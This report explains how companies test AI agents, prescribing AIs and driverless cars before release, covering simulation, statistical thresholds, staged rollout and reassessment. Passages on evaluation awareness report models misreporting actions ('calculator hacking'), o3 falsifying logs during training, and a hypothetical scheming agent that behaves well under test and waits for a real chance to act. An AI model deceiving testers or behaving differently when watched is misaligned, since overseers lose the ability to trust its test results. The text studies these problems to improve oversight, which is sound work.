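Suppose the assistant succeeds on 90% of 10,000 tasks in a simulated branch. The company then runs 100 of those tasks for real, with a clerk checking each one. In 8 tasks the assistant succeeds only in the simulation, and in 2 it succeeds only in reality. The estimated real success rate is 90% − 6 points, or 84%, with a standard error of about 3.1 points. The 100 real trials alone would give a standard error of about 3.7 points, so adding the simulation improves the estimate about as much as roughly 40 more real trials would.

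A better simulator would save more real trials. If its results differed from the real ones in only 2 of the 100 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. But 100 real trials provide little information about an error that should occur less than once in 4,000 tasks, however good the simulator is.

### Probing for hidden faults

Some differences leave no trace in records of normal operation, however long they are. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study robots with a dormant fault, meaning a weakness in a part that the current task doesn't use. Suppose a motor delivers only 35% of the movement it should. If the robot's present job never moves that motor, the command is always zero, and 35% of zero is still zero. Every possible record is therefore equally likely with and without the fault:

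P(record | fault) = P(record | no fault)

By Bayes' rule, a record in which a motor was never used cannot change the probability that the motor is faulty. An engineer who initially puts that probability at 20% should still put it at 20% after 1,000 hours of such observation, and the next job may need that motor.

The office has similar faults. The claim that the assistant is ready depends on the purchasing system holding every order until a reviewer approves it. If the assistant spends a month only drafting orders, the logs will look the same whether or not this control works. To find out, someone has to submit an unapproved order, preferably to a supplier who has agreed to ignore it, and see whether it goes through.

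Nguyen and Huynh's method has two stages. Both take place before anyone knows the robot's next task.

In the diagnosis stage, the robot makes short test movements, each using a particular motor. The program compares the robot's response with the responses predicted for a healthy motor and a faulty one, then updates the probability that each motor is faulty. It chooses the next movement by how much each option should reduce the expected harm to future tasks, relative to that option's cost.

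If the diagnosis raises an alarm, the recovery stage allows a few more movements, two in the main experiments, to estimate how much strength the motor has left. The controller then adjusts its commands. If the motor is known to have half its strength, the controller doubles them, up to the motor's limit.

The program then predicts the return, or total reward, for each possible task. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this prediction, it calculates a lower bound:

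L = μ − σ√[(1 − α) / α]

Here α is the tolerated chance that the return falls below L. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 5 and α = 0.1, the square root is √9 = 3, so L = 100 − 3 × 5 = 85. The robot uses the adjusted controller if the task requires a return of at least 80, but switches to a fallback if it requires 90.

The formula comes from Cantelli's inequality, which is cautious because it holds for any distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. If the returns followed a normal distribution, the bound would be about 93.6. Lowering α to 0.01 brings Cantelli's bound down to about 50. All of this assumes that the predicted mean and standard deviation are right.

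Nguyen and Huynh tested the method on six simulated robots. A return of 1 means the robot moves exactly as it should. The average return includes tasks on which the robot used the fallback.

| Robot | Faults detected | Average return | Best return from another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
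| Swimmer | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Ant | 55.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Humanoid | 16.5% | 0.992 | 0.993 |

The method had the highest return on four of the six. Its high return on the humanoid is misleading, because it missed more than four-fifths of the humanoid's faults. The humanoid has 16 motors that might be faulty, and each future task depends on one of them, so a missed fault spoils only one task in 16 and hardly lowers the average return. The more parts a system has, the more probes it takes to check them all.

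The lower bound also failed more often than it should have. In tests on four of the robots, with α set to 10%, the actual return fell below the bound 15.4% of the time. On two simulated walking tasks with faults of a severity the method had not been calibrated for, this happened 26.7% of the time, even though the robot used the fallback on 64% of tasks. The other methods did worse on the four robots, but a company that relied on the stated 10% would still have been overconfident.

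The method assumes that at most one part is faulty and that someone has built a probe for it. It also depends on a good model of how a fault affects the result. Nguyen and Huynh tried it on simulated supply chains in which a supplier delivered only part of each order. A single test response didn't reveal enough about the stock levels, delays and backlogs that affected the outcome. When demand doubled, the method wrongly classified 7.8% of contracts as ready, while the best alternative made no such errors. An office would do better to adopt the idea of testing dormant controls on purpose than to copy the formulas.

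### Rehearsing a release

Developers usually test language models on invented or especially difficult prompts, which give little idea of how often a problem will occur in ordinary use. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that uses past conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
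2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading method for each known kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate in the rehearsal as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It mainly compared the rehearsal with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the rehearsal correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model had produced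 any extremist content on those prompts. With smaller changes included, the rehearsal was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The rehearsal did less well against the simpler forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The team's first preregistered hypothesis was that the rehearsal would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The rehearsal was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Since nobody knows in advance which rates will change, the rehearsal is most useful as a warning of large changes.

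The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer guess.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in a sample of its own real conversations. Because the conversations were real, any remaining difference had to come from the rehearsal environment, which turned out to cause the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the rehearsal generated replies through different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

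Agents are harder to rehearse because the rehearsal has to include responses from their tools. Letting an untested agent use the live tools could cause the harm the rehearsal is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with the company's coding agent. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

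They then showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

But a plausible response can still be wrong. If the branch's purchasing system sends orders out without approval, an imitator given only the head office's logs will probably reply that the order is waiting for a reviewer. The rehearsal would then miss the fault, so the company still has to test whether the real system requires approval.

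According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, the company now uses the method before releases, alongside targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

### A target with no past traffic

A rehearsal requires records of conversations like those the new model will have. OpenAI had them because each model replaced a similar one in the same product. A branch that has never used an AI assistant has no such records.

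One option is to use traffic from another source. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. Old public data can therefore give a rough idea of the risks of a chat service, but nobody has shown that this works for agents.

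The branch could also use its records of work done by people. The assistant could read a real message from last year and propose a first action, which a clerk could compare with what the staff did. The record is less useful after that first action, because if the assistant asks the supplier a question that the clerk never asked, the old mail contains no answer. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only the next reply, but an order at the branch takes ten steps.

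Past records can't cover new abilities either. If the assistant is the first at the branch that can submit orders directly, no old message will show how people try to exploit that ability. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such sudden changes in what a model can do.

Even a rehearsal of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

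### When a model recognises a test

Tests may also mislead because the model recognises them and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model a full record of each session and asking whether the session was a test. They also checked whether GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned that someone was testing its alignment.

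| Type of session | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Rehearsals | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% |

The rehearsals seemed only slightly more like tests than real use did, which is a strong argument for the method. Ordinary tests were easy to recognise, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

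The problem of models recognizing tests can grow during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined o3, an older reasoning model, at several points in its training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this part of its training included no alignment tests. It also reasoned more about how someone might be grading or watching it. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a small training run in which researchers removed the examples that mentioned evaluation, and the model's awareness of being evaluated still increased.

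A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. In one test, o3 falsified a log 95.2% of the time late in this training but 0.7% of the time in the released version. Its rate of reasoning about grading or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its other reasons.

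*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) studied models with public weights and found that their awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. For the office assistant, this suggests that testers should worry more about whether anyone would really send the request than about inventing convincing staff names.

### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

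An agent can do more harm in real use than in tests, and this difference is especially hard to remove. Before developers trust an agent, they have to test it where it can't do serious harm. But to be useful after release, it usually needs some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. An agent that wanted to hide bad intentions could behave well until it was sure its actions had real effects.

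*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. Such an agent wouldn't have to classify every situation correctly. It could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only in the few situations that couldn't possibly be tests. Measuring whether it can recognise those situations runs into the same difficulty, because the direct way to find out is to release it. (Tests are not always safe either: in 2026, METR and Anthropic each reported that agents under test had affected real systems.)

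The post proposes using human experts as stand-ins for the AI. With help from AI tools, they would work in both a test environment and a real one with dangerous permissions, and try to tell which was which. They could run code, submit jobs to a computing cluster and search the internet for clues. Researchers would also train a classifier on records of the experts' work to check for patterns they had missed. If neither the experts nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, an AI of similar ability probably couldn't either.

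This is safer than letting the untrusted agent explore, but it takes a lot of resources, so researchers can try less demanding checks first. They can train a classifier on the opening prompts alone, which is completely safe but reveals little. They can also use records from a weaker model already in service, though that model may not have been trying to work out whether it was in a test.

The post acknowledges an important gap in the proposal. Language models can sometimes infer a surprising amount about where a text came from, and might use this to decide where to look for clues. The human experts couldn't do the same, so their failure wouldn't prove that the model would fail. The post also limits the proposal to AI at about the level of human experts, and accepts that it rules out only one way for an agent to deceive its testers.

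A commenter on the post raises the more basic objection that an agent in a billion real situations could wait for the one that looks most convincingly real. Testers who have examined far fewer situations can't show that none of the billion would reveal to the agent that it isn't being tested. This is a strong objection to any claim that a scheming agent will never find a chance to act. It is weaker when a company limits what the agent can do in any one situation, because the agent then gains little by waiting.

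Most failures that concern an office don't involve deception. An assistant that confuses two suppliers will also confuse them in a sandbox that includes that choice. But even an honest assistant may do worse when its actions have real effects, because no safe test fully reproduces how suppliers, customers and staff react to them. Learning about those reactions requires letting the assistant do some real work, starting with a few tasks where the company can tolerate mistakes.

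## Set the test size, the threshold and the stages of release

Before the office assistant gets real work, the company has to decide how many tests it must pass, what failure rate is low enough and which tasks it may start with. The number of tests is easy to work out if the assistant makes no errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough tasks that an assistant with exactly that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

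(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the number of trials needed is about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1%, the exact number is 299, so about 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1%. For a failure rate of one in 4,000, the rule gives the 12,000 tests in the assistant's claim.

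Testers who allow a failure or two need more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials for a rate below 1% | Trials for a rate below 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 12,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 19,000 |
| 2 | 628 | About 25,200 |

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest tasks, but it rejects many good agents. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 40,000, ten times better than the claim requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 12,000 tasks. If testers instead run 19,000 tasks and allow one failure, the chance of rejecting that assistant falls to about 8%.

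Testers have to set the test size and the threshold before they start. If they restart the count after every failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time will complete 300 tasks in a row without a failure after about 1,900 tasks on average.

The trials also have to be independent. *READY or Not* doesn't count repeated runs of one task as new cases, and it keeps cases from the same patient or customer together. If testers run 30 tasks ten times each, and the assistant always gets a given task right or always gets it wrong, 300 clean runs count as only 30. They support a failure rate below 9.5%, not below 1%.

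The rule holds only if the test cases are drawn from the same mix of work as the target's. If an agent completes 300 sandbox tasks without a failure, but only six involve similarly named suppliers, those six support only the claim that its failure rate on such tasks is below 39%. Such tasks make up 60% of the work at the branch. A random sample of 300 tasks from the branch's own work would include about 180 of them, even if nobody had noticed that similar names matter. Random sampling can therefore replace some of the work of describing a target in advance, but only if the company has access to the target's work and someone who can grade it.

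### How severity changes the threshold

A company can set a separate limit for each kind of failure by deciding how often it could put up with it. These are possible limits for an office with 200 tasks a day and 250 working days a year:

| Failure | Tolerated frequency | Tolerated rate | Clean tasks needed | Time to collect them in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy draft | 10 a day | 1 in 20 | 59 | Less than a day |
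| Wrong message or order sent | Once a month | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 | 12 weeks |
| Emptied mailbox | Once in 20 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 60 years |

The wait is about three times the interval between failures that the company would accept, so nobody can establish a very low failure rate by watching one office. Simulation can supply 3 million tasks faster, but they help only if the simulation reproduces the conditions that cause the catastrophe. Summer Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more runs there would not have revealed the danger.

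A more practical approach is to put a barrier in front of the catastrophe and test the agent and the barrier separately:

P(catastrophe) = P(agent attempts it) × P(barrier fails, given an attempt)

If the assistant never tries to delete a mailbox in 3,000 ordinary tasks, the rate of attempts is below about one in 1,000. If testers then try to delete mailboxes 3,000 times through the assistant's account and the mail system blocks every attempt, the barrier's failure rate is also below one in 1,000. Together, 6,000 trials support a rate below one in a million. (The confidence that both limits hold is at least 90%, not 95%.)

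This calculation assumes that the barrier stops the assistant's attempts as reliably as the testers'. If the assistant can delete mail through a route the testers overlooked, such as a filing rule that discards old messages, the one-in-a-million figure is wrong. The evidence for a very low rate therefore depends on knowing the routes to the catastrophe, and testers can't get that knowledge from clean tasks, however many they run.

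### Choosing which outputs people review

An agent that fails too often on its own may still be good enough if people check the right part of its work. READY, which Scale AI published in September 2026, is a framework for finding the cheapest way to arrange such checks. In its worked example, a medical audit, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives one of four verdicts and states how confident it is.

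1. Each agent answers all 750 cases. The evaluators split the cases at random into 375 for development and 375 that they hold out.
2. On the development cases, they try different confidence thresholds. The hospital would accept verdicts at or above the threshold and send the rest to a clinician. The evaluators choose the cheapest threshold that reaches the target reliability plus a margin of 5 percentage points.
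3. They freeze the threshold and apply it to the held-out cases. The system qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The reliability of agent and reviewers together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the hospital accepts without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the others. The average cost of a case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review. If both costs are fixed, the cheapest threshold is the one that sends the fewest cases to review. (The conformal threshold for supplier records limited the assistant's own errors, whereas this one depends on the reviewers too.)

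*READY or Not* applied the method to 16 systems with a target of 76%. Four of them illustrate the range of results:

| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

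Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The formula implies that about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 passed more cases to clinicians. If a run cost $1 and a review $20, the average case would cost $6.92 with Sonnet 5 and $8.84 with GPT-5.4.

GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy but was the only system that failed to qualify. Its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but 375 cases were too few to rule out a true value below 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which gave the evaluators few thresholds to choose from. None short of full review met the target plus the margin.

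The margin in the second step matters because a threshold that only just reaches the target on the development cases has often done so partly by luck. Across the targets in the study, 46% of the chosen thresholds qualified without the margin and 95% with it.

Across the 16 systems, the correlation between accuracy and routing quality (the AUROC of the agent's confidence) was −0.12. With so few systems, the 95% interval runs from about −0.58 to +0.40, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. Even so, a buyer can't infer a system's routing quality from its accuracy.

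The share of cases sent to review at a single target is also only a rough guide. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better routing signal, but Qwen had to send 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. The paper recommends comparing systems over a range of targets.

### The reviewers' 90%

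The evaluators assumed, without measuring it, that the clinicians reviewing cases would resolve 90% of those sent to them, so none of these systems could be more than 90% reliable. Xue and colleagues report that every system sent all its cases to review once the target reached about 85%. This is partly because of the 5-point margin, which means that a target of 85% requires 90% on the development cases, the same rate assumed for the reviewers.

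The cases an agent is unsure about may also be harder than average for people. The paper therefore calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify. It is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital that chose Luna would have almost no margin for errors by tired reviewers, so it would need to measure its reviewers' success rate first.

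READY can add a limit on severe failures, but its main results count all wrong verdicts equally, whether the agent missed a kidney injury or reported one that never happened. Even if a severe failure never occurred in the 375 held-out cases, its true rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

Xue and colleagues state that a deployment profile does not transfer to a different workflow and isn't meant to. This is because the lower bound applies to cases drawn from the same population as the 750, and both the agent's accuracy and the usefulness of its confidence can change with the work. Even the same audit at another hospital could involve a different population of patients.

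### Utah's prescribing pilot

In a staged release, an agent starts with few permissions and close review, and both loosen as evidence accumulates. Utah's 2026 prescribing pilot is unusually explicit about the stages. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments for the skin to adults. It selects from preapproved treatments on the basis of facial images and structured clinical data. Severe acne and drugs taken by mouth are out of scope. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the stages, to which the last column adds the rule of three:

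| Stage | Patients | Physician's role | Error rate that a clean stage would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Below 3% |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them | Below 0.6%, if the review covers every patient |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week | Depends on the sample |

A mistake that affects one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in stage 1. It would almost certainly appear in stage 2, but about five patients would already have the wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but not for a heart drug, so the patient thresholds make sense only with the narrow scope.

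The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), holds the company to that scope. Nolla may offer only the services in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. The permission lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system needs review as a medical device.

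Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Whether the AI should then move to stage 2 depends on what the disagreements are about, since prescribing a slightly weak cream matters much less than prescribing one the patient is allergic to.

### Conditions for widening and withdrawing

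The number of patients determines how long a stage lasts, but the company and its regulator also need to agree on what result would end it. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has such a condition. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before starting the next, and the state can change or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks. In every phase, the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician.

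The state reports in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic was still in phase 1 after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between its AI and the physicians by medical risk, and none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate". The state didn't yet have good evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them to later phases.

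Accounts differ on how many cases phase 1 covers. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefit company, says it covers the first 250 patients, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) says it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. If there were ten groups, 250 error-free prescriptions in each would support an error rate below 1.2% per group, but 250 spread evenly over all ten would support only a limit of 11% per group.

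For the office assistant, the company could start with 60 tasks a day and have reviewers check every one. After 600 tasks without a serious error, which supports a serious error rate below 0.5%, it could let the assistant handle all 200 daily tasks but still require approval for outside mail and orders. Later, it could let meeting confirmations go out without approval and check a random sample of them.

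The claim allows about one serious error a month, so the company shouldn't withdraw the assistant after a single one. At that rate, four or more in a month would happen only about 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable trigger for withdrawal. The company should suspend the assistant immediately if an order gets past the approval rule, because the claim depends on that rule working.

### Whether early stages resemble later ones

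Each stage of a release is a source environment, and the next stage is its target. In the Utah pilots, for example, the physician sees a prescription after the AI has chosen it, so dropping the physician's approval after stage 1 doesn't change what the AI would choose for a given patient. The physicians' corrections in stage 1 are therefore good evidence about stage 2, provided the patients are similar and the physicians notice the mistakes. A count of injured patients would be worse evidence, because the physicians prevent some injuries in stage 1.

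READY relies on the same fact when it tries many thresholds on one set of saved answers. If people step in while the agent is working, *READY or Not* requires new runs, because the intervention changes what happens next. Good results while a clerk answers the office assistant's questions about suppliers don't show what the assistant would do without the clerk.

The people may change too. If only five of the first 100 acne patients have dark skin, and all five get correct prescriptions, that supports only the claim that the error rate for that group is below 45%. Users may also behave differently once they know that no physician checks a request beforehand. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that an outside team attacked Doctronic's system and found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.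 In phase 1, a physician would still have to approve a request from someone who exploited a weakness.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of phase 1, but it doesn't settle whether phase 1 results can justify phase 3, when physicians will review only a random sample of renewals.

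Sampling also delays the discovery of errors. Suppose an AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and a physician checks 20. The physician will find a wrong one about every five weeks, by which time the AI will have issued about ten. One precaution is to loosen one restriction at a time and keep a random tenth of cases under the old rules, so that a difference between the two groups shows up early. Another is to wait long enough between stages for a harm to appear. A hundred patients might sign up within days, but a bad skin reaction could take weeks to appear.

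### Reassessment after a change

After a change of model, tools or users, how much testing the company has to repeat depends on what changed, and *READY or Not* sets out three rules:

- If only an assumption changes, such as the reliability target or the reviewers' success rate, recalculate from the existing records.
- If the definition of success changes, score the saved runs again, provided they contain everything the new definition needs.
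- If the agent, harness, tools, environment or population of cases changes materially, run the agent again.

Suppose a hospital measures its clinicians and finds that they resolve 80% of the cases they review, not 90%. GPT-5.4 needs a resolution rate of 80.5%, so it no longer qualifies with its present threshold. Sonnet 5 needs 67.7% and still qualifies. The hospital can work this out without running either agent again.

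*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for the harder changes. Calibration here means qualifying an agent for its new setting, not matching its confidence to its success rate. The procedure fixes the new setting's requirements in a numbered contract, then marks each one to be preserved, transformed, added or retired. If the office assistant moves to a branch that reports its spending monthly instead of weekly, the spending limit might stay but the report would change. The assistant can't add up weekly totals, because some weeks fall in two months, so it has to use the daily records. Every later figure that depends on the totals then needs checking again.

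Each check has one of four results: pass, fail, unknown or not run. Only a pass counts, and passing with a simulated tool doesn't count as a pass for the real system. These rules prevent some easy mistakes. When Liu and colleagues tested an agent on a set of web tasks, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts, so a plain success rate would have been a poor measure of the agent. Of 60 invented financial records, five passed a check of the numbers but broke the reporting rules.

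On a third set, of 100 items, two models each solved cases that the other missed, so a better average is not enough to approve a replacement. Suppose a new model fixes 40 of the old model's errors on 1,000 office tasks but makes 30 new ones, raising the number of correct tasks from 930 to 940. If the old errors were clumsy drafts and the new ones are wrong orders, the office is worse off.

Some of those changes may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on difficult coding tasks in which a median of 13% switched between pass and fail when researchers changed the harness. The same share switched when they changed nothing and ran the tasks again. Testers should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one to see how many differences the change caused.

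The procedure is sensible but unproven. The three audits show what simple scores miss, but the experiments to test whether the full procedure leads to more acceptable work for the money are only planned. The procedure also depends on knowing that something has changed. Liu and colleagues record a model's identity as unverified when they can't confirm it, which at least alerts the company that a supplier might have replaced the model.

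Frequent model updates also limit how much evidence live work can provide. The office assistant needs 12 weeks to complete 12,000 tasks, so if its supplier replaces the model every two months, no version will be in use long enough to complete them. The company would have to get most of its evidence by replaying stored requests, start each new version at an early stage of release, and keep the old one available in case it has to switch back.

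## A worked case: driverless taxis entering new cities

Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, regularly updates its cars' software and adds cities, so it has to judge readiness repeatedly. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo's public service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and a limited service began in Austin in 2024. Waymo added San Antonio in February 2026. It has published an outline of how it approves releases and must report safety defects to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, so outsiders can compare the approval process with some of what happened afterwards.

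### What Waymo approves

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the process from inside the company. Each decision concerns one release of the driving software in a context with four parts:

- the vehicle and the way Waymo operates it
- the operational design domain (ODD), or the conditions in which the car may drive
- the cities
- the size of the deployment

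The cities are separate from the ODD because the same permitted conditions can be common in one city and rare in another. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities that share an ODD allowing rain up to a certain intensity but have different weather.

Approval also sets limits on the release. Waymo can exclude conditions such as denser fog, send the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide those miles among cities. Suppose the injury-crash rate in a new city might be as high as 3 per million miles. A cap of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of injury crashes to at most 0.6. But by the rule of three, 200,000 miles without an injury crash would support only the claim that the rate is below 15 per million. A cap low enough to limit the harm therefore provides little evidence from the new city, so at first most of the evidence has to come from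 simulation, test driving and other cities.

### The twelve criteria

Waymo's reviewers assess each release against twelve criteria. The grouping here is not Waymo's, and several criteria would fit more than one group.

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | System safety | Whether the analysis covers hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
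| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| | High-severity assessment | Whether tests cover foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones turn up |
| Competence | Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter |
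| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Response to hazards | Collision avoidance | How well the car avoids crashes when other road users create the danger |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
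| Oversight | Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm that each known bug could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| | Field safety | Whether staff monitor cars in service and can suspend them |

None of the twelve directly measures the car's own calibration. The closest check happens after release, when staff compare the fleet's performance with the predictions used to approve its release.

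The criterion on impeded progress penalizes excessive caution. A car that stopped whenever it was unsure would block traffic, and on a fast road it could cause a crash. Reviewers therefore have to weigh needless stops against failures to stop. In the school-bus and flood cases below, the car drove on when it should have stopped or stayed where it was.

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. One criterion refers to situations with a frequency above "X%" without giving a value for X. A reader can judge whether Waymo's criteria are sensible, but not whether a given release's results were good enough.

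Waymo sets its targets before each round of evaluation, which prevents reviewers from adjusting them to fit the result. It doesn't combine the criteria into a single score or formally rank them, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Keeping the criteria separate avoids the problems of a combined score but leaves a lot to judgement.

Three groups of Waymo employees make that judgement. Each criterion has an owner, who proposes a target and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves the targets and the release, including the mileage for each city. A separate Waymo team challenges the process and documents the argument for it.

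### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a media report of this one event, and judged that there had probably been others (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

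Waymo gives the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes moved off because the software determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

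The recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, covered 3,067 cars, on which Waymo had already installed the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks or so between the broad rollout and the end of the repair. That is one citation per 1.5 million miles. Most of those miles had no school bus in them, so the rate that matters to a child getting off a bus is the rate per encounter, which the filing doesn't include. If the cars met 600 stopped buses in that time, 12 violations would be a failure rate of 2%.

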